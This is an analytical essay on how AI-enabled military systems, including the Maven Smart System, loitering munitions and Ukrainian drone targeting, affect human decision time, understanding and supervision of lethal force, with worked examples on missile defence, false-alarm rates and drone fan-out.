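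AI can reduce *R* and increase *D*. Faster processing adds little time, since even an instantaneous system would give the operator only six more seconds. Earlier detection can add far more, for instance if software picks a faint echo out of the clutter or merges the ship's data with data from an aircraft that can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon. The adversary chooses *v*, and can also reduce *D* by making missiles that fly lower or reflect less radar.

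In this case a faster machine gives the person more time. A system that took 30 seconds to respond would leave the operator none against the fast missile. Bode and Watts attribute the loss of deliberative control partly to "the speeds at which these systems operate", but here the attacker's speed shortens the decision, and the five-second response time is mainly evidence that the designers expected short windows. For defence against missiles, then, the 2021 forecast depends on whether missiles become faster or harder to see more quickly than sensors improve, which would reduce human control. An operator who needs 30 seconds to judge a target can do so only if the missile flies slower than about 630 metres per second. Instantaneous processing would raise that limit to about 750, which the fast missile would still exceed.

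### From approval to veto

Suppose the rules require a person to approve every shot, and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge a target but has only 16 before the missile arrives. Either the missile arrives while the operator is still deciding, or the operator approves the shot without having judged the target. A commander who expects this problem can accept the risk, tell crews to approve quickly, or change the default so that the weapon fires unless someone stops it.

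American policy calls autonomous weapons "operator-supervised" if operators can override them but they can select and engage targets "without further operator input after activation" (Directive 3000.09, quoted in Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*). Under this reversed default, the decision time in the formula becomes the time the operator has to veto an attack. With a gun, that time ends when the gun fires, but a crew that can destroy an interceptor in flight has a few more seconds, until the interceptor reaches its target.

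In an invented example, a crew sees 100 tracks and runs out of time to judge 20 of them, of which 18 are missiles and 2 are friendly aircraft. If each shot needs approval, the weapon fires at none of the 20, so the two aircraft survive and the 18 missiles keep flying towards the ship. If the crew has only a veto, the weapon fires at all 20. The crew judges 80 tracks under either rule, but switching from approval to veto shifts the danger from the ship to the people in the two aircraft. Few commanders under attack would hesitate to make that switch. It would be reckless near a busy air route in peacetime, where most of the unjudged tracks might be airliners.

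Approval can also turn into a veto in practice while the written rule stays the same. The rule may still prevent firing without the crew's approval, but if the crew learns to approve unless something looks wrong, it changes the outcome only when it objects. Shorter decision windows push crews towards this habit because agreeing takes less time than checking.

Training helps with only part of the problem. Devitt accepts that soldiers and pilots can practise quick responses, including ethical ones, until they become almost automatic. She argues that slow, reflective reasoning cannot be sped up in the same way, though she notes that researchers dispute whether thinking divides neatly into fast and slow kinds. Her conclusion holds either way, because if weighing evidence takes half a minute, a crew with four seconds can act only on what its members have already decided or rehearsed.

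### From sensor to strike

In most attacks on land targets, no incoming missile limits the time for a decision. Armed forces work through a targeting cycle: they find a possible target, identify and locate it, check that they may lawfully attack it, rank it against others, assign a weapon, fire, and assess the damage. AI can shorten nearly every step.

The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how it works. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. The user selects one, compares the available weapons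 by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the software through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began in 2020. According to MeriTalk (2024), General John Cogbill of the corps said in August 2024 that the first exercises shortened the path to an attack by using AI to pick out possible targets and then passing them digitally to the unit that would fire. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* says such technologies cut the time from identifying a target to attacking it "from days to minutes". That range covers the whole process, so it does not show how much of the saving came from the time people spend considering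 whether to attack.

The best-known staffing figure comes from the same exercises. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the American cell for urgent targets during the 2003 Iraq war. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She does not publish the measure of performance, and she withholds operational details because the system is in use. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. The count of 20 excludes the people who built and maintained the software, some of whom worked beside the soldiers.

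Probasco reports that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### What officials counted in 2025 and 2026

Wartime figures count the targets that American forces struck. The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. The 2025 figures in the table come from the American campaign against the Houthi movement in Yemen. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, compares that campaign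 with the Iran campaign and others but does not say whether Maven was used in Yemen.

| Campaign | Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, 2025 | 52 days | Over 1,000 | Just under 20 | US government |
| Iran, 2026 | First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | US Central Command |
| Iran, 2026 | First 96 hours | Over 2,000 | About 500 | Defense Department |
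| Iran, 2026 | 38 days | Over 13,000 | About 342 | White House |

Vision of Humanity (2026) gives Central Command's figure for the opening day, and Terrill (2026) gives the 96-hour count in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The White House published the 38-day total on 8 April, and Stanley repeated it in September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That total is consistent with an outside estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

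All the totals come from the government that carried out the strikes. Airwars also warns that targets, strikes and munitions are different units, because several strikes may hit one target and one strike may use several bombs. The totals do not show how many targets Maven found. Stanley said that the campaign "leveraged" the system, which could mean anything from proposing a target to finding an aircraft to strike a target that people had chosen years before. Al-Monitor asked the Pentagon and Palantir how Maven had performed in the war, and both declined to comment.

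After the first four days, American forces struck about 11,000 more targets in 34 days, or roughly 324 a day, a third of the opening day's number. Armed forces usually prepare a target list before a war, so the first day's total probably reflects that list and the aircraft available more than how many new targets software can find in 24 hours.

It is hard to tell how much Maven contributed to the pace. CSIS calls the first day's thousand targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. But Airwars notes that the US military described the firepower of those 24 hours as roughly "double the scale" of the first day in Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. Firepower and targets are different measures, but the gap between a tenfold increase and a doubling is large. The contrast with Yemen is larger still, about eighteen to one, but it is even weaker evidence of Maven's effect,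 because Iran had far more to attack and the United States fought a much bigger campaign there.

No public staffing figure for these operations is comparable to the one from the exercises. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Those are people with access to a general planning tool, and many never work on targeting. The Marines, for instance, now file routine situation reports through it. The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 therefore still rests on exercises from 2023 and 2024.

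### Speed imposed and speed chosen

The sea-skimming missile and the strike campaign both involve haste, but for different reasons. The missile forces the defender to act within a fixed time to prevent harm, while the armed force running the campaign could wait but prefers to strike sooner. A practical test for telling imposed speed from chosen speed is to ask what would happen if nobody decided for another hour. The missile would hit the ship in that time, but a bunker would still be there to strike.

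AI affects the two cases in opposite ways. Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, argues that AI-enabled forces shorten the time for decisions and with it "the window for human judgement" (Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*). That may be true where a force sets its own pace, though she offers no measurements. It is wrong for the ship, where faster processing gives the operator more seconds to decide.

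Many attacks lie between the two. A mobile rocket launcher may drive away ten minutes after it fires, which gives the attacker a deadline even if the launcher doesn't threaten them directly, although it may fire at someone else tomorrow. Speed can also protect the attacker's own side. According to the news site Hvylya, an unnamed source told The Washington Post that Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations", and the report added that this reduced Iran's ability to strike back. If that is right, working faster gave the planners' side valuable protection. The planners still chose to work that fast, and they could have weighed that protection against longer checks on each target.

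The speed one side chooses for its weapons also limits how long the other side has to decide. The missile's designers chose 1,020 metres per second, which leaves the ship's crew 16 seconds to respond. Each side can then say that the other forced it to hurry, which is one way competition drives delegation to machines.

A strike during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi shows how hard it can be to classify a single case. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that while most surveillance was trained on his compound in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. A commander with troops on the ground might reasonably have felt that an unknown vehicle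 left no time to wait. But without the software, nobody would have had to make a decision about that vehicle. Earlier detection gives people more time to consider each threat, but also more decisions to make.

### Where the saved time goes

The case for faster processing is that machines take over the drudgery, leaving people more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, made this argument in a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes. He said that before such software, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The figure is his recollection, and he cites no study to support it. But it is believable that gathering data took much more time than analysis, given printouts from terminals in different places and more drone video than anyone could watch.

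When software speeds up the gathering of information, whether a person has more time for each target depends on how many more targets arrive. For example, an analyst with one target in a ten-hour day who spends 3 percent of it thinking has 18 minutes for that decision. If software cuts the gathering to half the day and the workload stays the same, the analyst has 300 minutes. If the workload grows tenfold, each target gets 30 minutes, which is still more than before. If it grows fiftyfold, each gets 6 minutes, a third of the original time. The break-even point is a little under seventeenfold. The factor of fifty is based on an anonymous official cited by CSIS, who credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase.

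The army's goals suggest that it wanted output. General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps and later Central Command, judged Maven's developers by the efficiency of targeting, Probasco writes, and the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour concerns volume. When a cell shrinks from 2,000 people to 20, most of the time saved has gone into reducing staff. Nobody in these accounts set a minimum time for looking at a target, though none of this rules out better judgement.

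Some evidence from the exercises favours the optimists. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also heard of operators who switched off algorithms when their accuracy dropped. People with no time to question a machine would not have done either. But users in an exercise are supposed to look for faults, and they are not under fire.

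Evidence from actual operations is thinner. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports that during the Iran campaign, a tool at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, produced a daily summary in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five people hours. The figure comes from one official, concerns transport, and doesn't show how those people used the time saved. Some software is meant to slow attacks. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* mentions warning systems that can pause an engagement when they detect civilians passing by or the symbols on humanitarian sites, but it doesn't report how often they have done so.

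The journalist Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. She thinks people's ability to check is quietly eroding, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). One targeter's experience doesn't show how common the habit is. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 also warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

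Data on civilian deaths might settle some of this, if more careful checking led to fewer deaths. Shabibi studied Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017, and found no evidence that the algorithms had reduced civilian harm. But the military keeps secret which strikes used them, so he could only compare time periods, not strikes with and without AI.

According to Manson, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. American forces struck about 342 a day in Iran. "Process" may cover much less than a full nomination, but if the numbers are even roughly comparable, the limit on the campaign was aircraft, munitions or human approval rather than software. In that case, commanders could have spent more time on each target without striking fewer, provided they had enough people to do the checking, a possibility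 neither camp emphasizes.

Stanley says he wants this division of labour, with machines for fast processing and a human who "will analyze the situation" and apply context and legal intent. In Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, he added that he was very worried about mistakes as the pace rose. On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard base, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible, and the cause was reportedly out-of-date intelligence. Armed forces made such errors long before AI, as Breaking Defense points out, and nobody has shown that Maven proposed this target or that haste caused the mistake. But the school was a fixed target, and the building itself posed no threat that required a decision within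 seconds, so it would be useful to know how long anyone spent checking it and how old the pictures were.

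## Whether operators can understand what complex systems are doing

Extra seconds help operators only if they can tell what the machine has done and where it may have gone wrong. Watts and Bode expect this to become harder as weapons take on more complex tasks. "Complex" can refer to at least three difficulties. A machine may carry out more of the steps between detecting a target and striking it. It may use a learned model, which engineers train on many examples instead of writing rules for it. Nobody can simply inspect such a model to find out why it produced a particular output. The machine may also work in surroundings unlike those in its training data.

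One weapon can present all three difficulties, but each hides something different from the operator and weakens a different condition of meaningful control.

| Source of complexity | What the operator sees | What the operator does not see | Condition that fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps done by the machine | A finished result, such as a symbol or a recommended target | Which step went wrong, and how doubtful the earlier steps were | Capacity to scrutinise the machine's choice |
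| A learned model | A label, often with a score | Which features of the image produced the label | Functional understanding of how the system selects targets |
| Surroundings unlike the training data | The same kind of label and score as before | That the scene differs from anything in the training data | Situational understanding |

The last column simplifies, since an operator who doesn't understand how a system selects targets will also struggle to question its choices.

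### Errors along the chain

Suppose a program finds an object in drone video, tracks it between frames, classifies it, works out its position and checks that position against a map of permitted areas. If each of the five steps is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five will be right in 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of cases. Nearly one result in four would contain an error, although a test of any single step would show a 95 percent success rate. For the whole chain to be right 95 percent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99 percent of the time.

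Real errors tend to occur together. Fog that hides half a lorry may spoil both the tracking and the classification, so the errors affect fewer cases and the chain is right more than 77 percent of the time. Depending on how much the errors overlap, a chain with the same error rate at each step could be right anywhere from 75 to 95 percent of the time, and only a test of the whole chain would show the actual figure.

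Correct and incorrect results look alike to an operator. If a tracker loses a vehicle behind a barn and picks up a different one on the other side, the symbol on the map does not show the switch. A Patriot crew had a similar problem in 2003, when the computer labelled a British jet as a missile. Designers can reduce the problem by displaying the original frames, the track and the map position, which gives an operator with enough time several places to look for errors. Before Maven, people moved detections from one system to the next by hand, which was slow but gave someone a chance to notice a mistake at every transfer.

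*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the work of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on these weapons, warns that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody intended. It also warns that backup measures against this may add complexity or weaken the operator's oversight.

### Labels without reasons

After the loss of the British jet, investigators could criticise Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles because someone had written them down. A learned model has no such written criteria. Its output depends on a large set of numbers that were adjusted during training until its labels matched those in the training examples. An engineer can print out every number and still not know whether the model recognises a rocket launcher by its tubes or by the muddy fields that surrounded launchers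 in the training pictures.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for UNIDIR, the drone and surveillance researcher Arthur Holland Michel (2020) separates predictability from understandability. An AI system should do what people expect, and do it for reasons people can understand. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, draw on his report to divide predictability into two kinds. A system is technically predictable if it performs as accurately as it did in tests or earlier use, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions.

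A model can be accurate on average without being predictable in each case. It might get 95 percent of its labels right in every test while nobody can say in advance which 5 percent will be wrong. An operator who has to judge a single label therefore can't tell from the test results whether it is correct. Holland Michel adds that a system that keeps learning during a mission may acquire behaviour that nobody has tested, which makes even its average performance uncertain.

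Lawyers have not settled whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. In the law of war, to discriminate is to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. The question is the first of ten in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026).

These worries apply only to some military software. Armed forces have used decision-support systems since the 1970s, and the early ones relied on decision trees, whose branches a person can follow. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another, and that critics should specify which system they mean.

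### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical area with 1,000 vehicles and other objects, 20 are military. A classifier with a sensitivity of 95 percent flags 95 percent of the military objects, or 19. If its specificity is also 95 percent, it correctly ignores 95 percent of the 980 civilian objects and flags the other 49. Of its 68 alarms, 19 are right, or about 28 percent.

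In general, the share of alarms that are right is:

*A* = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *p*))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *t* is the specificity, and *p* is the share of objects that are military. In the next table, which is also illustrative, only *p* changes.

| Share of objects that are military | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 95 percent |
| 10 percent | 68 percent |
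| 2 percent | 28 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 9 percent |

The software is the same in every row. A unit that tested it on a range full of tanks would learn to trust its alarms, and could then use it in a town where nine out of ten alarms are false.

Many systems display a confidence score next to each label, but a score of 95 percent beside a lorry is not necessarily the chance that the lorry is military. The model calculates the score from the image and from what it learned in training, and a picture of one lorry doesn't show how many others in the district are civilian. Suppose half the training pictures showed military vehicles, and 95 of every 100 objects with this score were military. The image then multiplied the odds that an object was military by 19, from 1:1 to 19:1. If only 20 of every 1,000 objects in the operator's area are military, the same image raises the odds from 1:49 to 19:49,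 which is a 28 percent chance.

Engineers can correct the score if they know what share of the objects in an area are military. In a war, that share may differ from one road to the next and change when a column moves out overnight, and the software is partly meant to find out what it is.

A human check can make up for much of this. Suppose an analyst with separate information, who is also right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of object, reviews the 68 alarms. The analyst would confirm about 18 of the 19 military objects and only two or three of the 49 civilian ones, so nearly nine in ten of the confirmed targets would be right. This works only if the analyst's errors are independent of the machine's. An analyst who sees the same blurred frame, already labeled by the machine, may well make the same mistake or accept a wrong label.

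### Image recognition at the front

All of these calculations assume that the classifier performs as well in the field as in its tests. Holland Michel's second study for UNIDIR, *Known Unknowns*, gives reasons to doubt this, since battlefield data can contain gaps and errors or differ from the data the system's makers used (UNIDIR, 2021). Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because people can expect some failure but can't predict what it will be. Spazian and colleagues point out that this also makes responsibility hard to assign. It may be unfair to blame a commander for a fault that no one could have anticipated, yet the commander knew that all such systems sometimes fail.

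Fudzilla's *AI is rubbish at killing people* (2021) reports that an experimental US Air Force program received images from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, and then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was accurate perhaps 25 percent of the time, though its own data implied that it was doing better. This was one experiment with an older program, but it shows that a small change in the images can cause a program both to mislabel them and to mislead its users about its accuracy.

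More recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides fit drones with software that recognises targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that the range at which this software recognises a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Longer range does not mean greater accuracy, because a drone can still lock on to the wrong object from a kilometre away.

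Ukrainian developers constantly retrain the models to keep them accurate. The analyst Kateryna Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that they use classified battle data, often from a single sector of the front and for a particular type of drone. She said the type matters because a high-altitude reconnaissance drone views targets from a different angle and a greater distance than lower-flying drones. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, likewise found that drones with machine learning still needed people to identify a target, or to retrain the model for new or complex environments. Goncharuk, a Ukrainian expert, told Euromaidan Press that AI-based targeting "often failed to handle edge cases", and that drones guided through fibre-optic cables had proved far more effective.

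Other reports are more favourable. CSIS says that recognition software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, and that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. The second claim is about reaching the target rather than recognising it. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports a tenfold rise in one year in successful strikes with AI guidance, which could reflect better software or just ten times as many drones. The ministry's tests were demanding in some ways, since drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, pick out a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. But the testers told the companies what kind of vehicle to look for, and a test with one armoured target is little evidence of how often the software would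 choose a civilian van.

An enemy can also change the surroundings on purpose. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (June 2026) described Russian military vehicles with vivid stripes, which the Russians hoped would confuse Ukraine's drones. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory said the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images in the classifier's training data. He expected each pattern to work only briefly, until engineers retrained the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. A person would probably notice a striped lorry more easily than a green one, so an operator watching the video might not understand why the drone ignored it. A missed vehicle is mainly a lost opportunity for the attacker, but the greater danger for civilians is the opposite error, in which the drone mistakes something harmless for a target.

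### Twenty-four loitering munitions

Bode and Watts returned to the question of human control two years after the forecast, this time studying loitering munitions. Air defence systems mostly stay in one place, whereas a loitering munition may cover a large area and encounter surroundings its operator did not expect. They compiled a catalogue of 24 types from companies in ten states, published separately as *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), and studied how armed forces had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. As with the air defence catalogue, they relied on public sources and chose the systems deliberately, including leading Israeli and American products, systems from newer producers such as Turkey, weapons with a combat record, and some that never entered service.

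All 24 systems appear to have at least some automated navigation. Manufacturers say most require a person to approve the target, and most let the operator break off an attack. At least eight seem to include software that recognises targets or objects. Fourteen can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, and companies market several of the systems for fighting in cities.

The Israeli Harpy, from the first generation of loitering munitions in the 1980s and early 1990s, searches for radar signals. If the radar switches off, the Harpy abandons its attack and resumes circling. A radar signal is a fairly distinctive sign of a military target, but a newer, small munition over a town has to identify targets among cars, doorways and people. Bode and Watts note that most target recognition software is reliable only for large and distinct objects such as tanks, and that telling a combatant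 from a civilian depends on context.

They conclude that the weapons appear to have a "latent capability" to find and strike targets without further human intervention. They also conclude that the spread of such technology has already reduced the quality of human control and made it less certain where, when and against whom a weapon will use force. They recommend that states prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions.

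The study is better evidence of what companies offer than of what operators understand. Bode and Watts themselves stress that firms may exaggerate autonomy to win customers and play it down before the UN. For example, the Turkish manufacturer STM had advertised its Kargu-2 drone as using machine learning to strike fixed and moving targets. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Kargu-2s might have attacked fighters in Libya without immediate human supervision. STM's chief executive then said that the drone's AI was mostly for navigation.

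Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 systems, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. Most of the unpredictability they describe must therefore have come from longer flights, wider areas and populated surroundings rather than from learned models. This supports the forecast's claim that operators face harder tasks but weakens the link between those tasks and advances in AI. The learned models now flying in Ukraine would add a second difficulty.

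### How far testing can replace understanding

People control many machines whose inner workings they cannot explain. A soldier with a guided missile needs to know its range, what confuses its seeker and how often it misses, but doesn't need to understand its circuits. Commanders also rely on other soldiers, whose brains nobody can inspect. If tests show where a system works and where it fails, an operator can use it only where it works. UNIDIR's findings are compatible with this approach. Spazian and colleagues consider limited autonomy feasible and potentially lawful for certain tasks and conditions, though they think systems that carry out a whole mission alone are probably neither.

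This reply is convincing against anyone who demands that operators understand every calculation. But Bode and Watts ask only for a functional understanding that includes a system's known weaknesses. Article 36 also asks for "sufficient" understanding, because without it users cannot predict what a weapon will do. So the disagreement is mainly about how many of a system's weaknesses testing can reveal.

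If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent, provided that the tests resemble the conditions of use. But those conditions vary. If terrain, season, weather, time of day, viewing angle and the appearance of the target each vary in just four ways, there are 4,096 combinations, and running 300 tests of each would take over 1.2 million tests. These figures are illustrative, and testers can run fewer tests because results in light rain are some evidence of performance in drizzle, but they then have to guess where performance drops sharply. According to a Naval Postgraduate School report, no practical dataset can cover every event in a real environment, and developers of AI often lack the explicit specification against which engineers check ordinary software.

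Simulation makes tests cheaper, but simulated conditions can differ from real ones. DSIAC's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* gives the example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where its sensors pick up very different scenes. Even long use on public roads, where nobody is trying to deceive the system, may leave its behaviour unexplained. Cummings (2026) reports that half of self-driving cars' crashes involve another vehicle hitting them from behind, compared with about 30 percent for human drivers. She suspects that the cars often brake for obstacles that aren't there. Shadows or a low sun may be the cause, but nobody knows for certain, and cautious braking for real obstacles could account for some of the difference.

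Testing works least well against an enemy who studies the system and looks for conditions the testers left out. Retraining the system to fix a weakness can also make old test results partly out of date. Engineers who retrain a classifier to recognise striped vehicles, for example, may change how it labels other things. Operators who had learned the old model's weaknesses then have to learn the new model's. Frequent retraining can therefore improve a weapon's accuracy while reducing what its users know about it, unless someone repeats the tests and tells them the results.

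### Whether explanations help

Designers can also try to make a model less opaque. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood describes a growing body of research on "explainable AI", which aims to make AI systems understandable to the people concerned. A display might highlight the part of an image that led to a label, which could reveal that the model had reacted to the mud rather than the launcher. It might also warn that an image looks unlike the training data, which an ordinary confidence score may not show.

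In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) considers such efforts important but warns that they make the interface more complex, which can itself compromise human control. Someone with ten seconds to decide may not have time to read an explanation. Additional AI also generates some explanations. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir claims that users of its MetaConstellation software can ask for clarification of the system's outputs in plain English. A fluent answer may be helpful, but it may not accurately describe how the system produced the original recommendation.

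Finding out whether operators make better decisions with such aids takes an experiment in which people judge both right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations. Design arguments and advertisements cannot show this. The researchers must also count how often people accept wrong recommendations separately from how often they reject right ones, because an aid can reduce total mistakes while increasing the first kind. In a hypothetical experiment, 10 of 100 recommended targets are wrong. Without explanations, operators reject 5 of the wrong targets and 9 of the right ones, so they make 86 correct decisions. With explanations they become more trusting and reject only 3 of the wrong targets and 2 of the right ones, which makes 91 correct decisions. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise an improvement, even though operators now accept 7 wrong targets instead of 5.

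## How many machines and targets one person can supervise

An operator who understands one drone well may still lose track of twenty. Heavier demands on operators are the third pressure in the 2021 forecast, and robotics researchers have a measure for part of it. Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise at the same time:

*F* = *N* / *I* + 1

Here *F* is fan-out. *N* is neglect time, how long the operator can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *I* is interaction time, how long the operator then needs to restore it to that level.

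The computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out in 2003, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They defined it as one divided by the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, *I* / (*I* + *N*). A robot steered by hand takes up nearly all the person's time, so its fan-out is about 1. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. If three interactions fit into one neglect time, a person can attend to three other robots while the first works alone, which makes four in all. They call the result an upper bound, and it applies to robots that are alike and work independently.

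Neglect time depends on people as well as on the machine. Someone has to choose what counts as acceptable performance, and Crandall and colleagues note that a lower standard allows longer neglect. Olsen and Goodrich add that users who distrust a robot step in sooner. An armed force could therefore raise its fan-out without improving its drones, by tolerating more mistakes or by having operators who trust the drones too much. The measure of performance also matters, because if it is speed towards a goal, a drone flying quickly towards the wrong lorry scores well.

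### From five drones to twenty-one

If a drone works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of its operator's time, one person can run five such drones, and each gets 20 percent of that person's attention. If better AI lets each drone work alone for 300 seconds, one person can run 21 drones, and each gets less than 5 percent.

Each drone now gets just under 3 minutes of attention an hour, down from 12. At any moment 20 of the 21 drones are working unattended, compared with 4 of the original 5. Engineers improved the software and a commander gave each operator more drones. Both may have had good reasons, and nobody decided to reduce supervision.

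However, the loss of control is narrower than these percentages suggest. In both cases, a fully occupied operator handles 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds, so if a drone can attack only after asking for approval, each approval gets as much time as before. The operator no longer knows what the drone did during the five minutes before it asked, and is less likely to notice a fault that the drone doesn't report. If the drones may also attack between requests, the loss is much greater, because they can then make decisions to use force during the longer neglect time.

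A commander could also use the better software in other ways. The next table continues the illustrative case, and the operator is fully occupied in every row.

| Neglect time | Drones per operator | Time for each request | Attention per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 5 | 15 seconds | 20 percent |
| 300 seconds | 5 | 75 seconds | 20 percent |
| 300 seconds | 11 | 30 seconds | 9 percent |
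| 300 seconds | 21 | 15 seconds | 5 percent |

With five drones, the operator could spend five times as long on each request as before. But in the fan-out formula, a longer interaction time lowers the number of robots one person can operate. Olsen and Goodrich therefore make it a design goal to reduce the effort of interaction without making the robots less effective. That is sensible when the effort is clicking through menus. When a request concerns an attack, however, the operator spends part of the interaction time judging it, and a designer who shortens the interaction may be removing the judgement that Article 36 wanted to protect.

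### Machines that have to wait

The table assumes that the drones take turns. In practice two may need help at once, or one may need help without the operator noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time, *W*, to the formula:

*F* = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

An average wait of 10 seconds cuts the fan-out from 21 to 13, and one of 45 seconds cuts it to 6, hardly more than before the AI improved.

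An operator at maximum fan-out is also busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping below that level would limit the operator to 14 drones. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing model predicts that at least one of the 14 would still be waiting 37 percent of the time, with an average wait of 18 seconds. With five drones and the same software, the average wait would be about 3 seconds. A mapping drone can easily circle for 18 seconds, but the crew facing the fast missile in the earlier example had only 16 seconds to decide.

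Such queues can form even when the average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robots to learn manual tasks would be busy between 8.5 and 31 percent of the time, depending on the task. The estimate extrapolates from single robots, and the paper warns that the averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long the waits can be.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays in an experiment with 12 participants. Nine were active-duty officers or members of an officer training programme, and none had operational experience with drones. Each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission against air defences, in two half-hour sessions. One session contained 7 events that forced a change of plan and the other 13. The researchers gave three people each one of four displays:

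- a table of times and targets;
- a graphical timeline with the same information;
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Drones waited 82 seconds on average for the operator to solve a problem the operator had noticed, and 35 seconds when queued behind another drone. When the operator failed to notice a problem, the average delay was 264 seconds, counting only periods when the operator was doing nothing else. These delays made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one.

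When the researchers put the delays into the formula, the predicted number of drones per person in the busier session fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. It fell by 36 percent even with the veto display, which was supposed to relieve the operator of most of the work. Users of the display with recommendations became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell judged that these users weren't effectively controlling their four drones.

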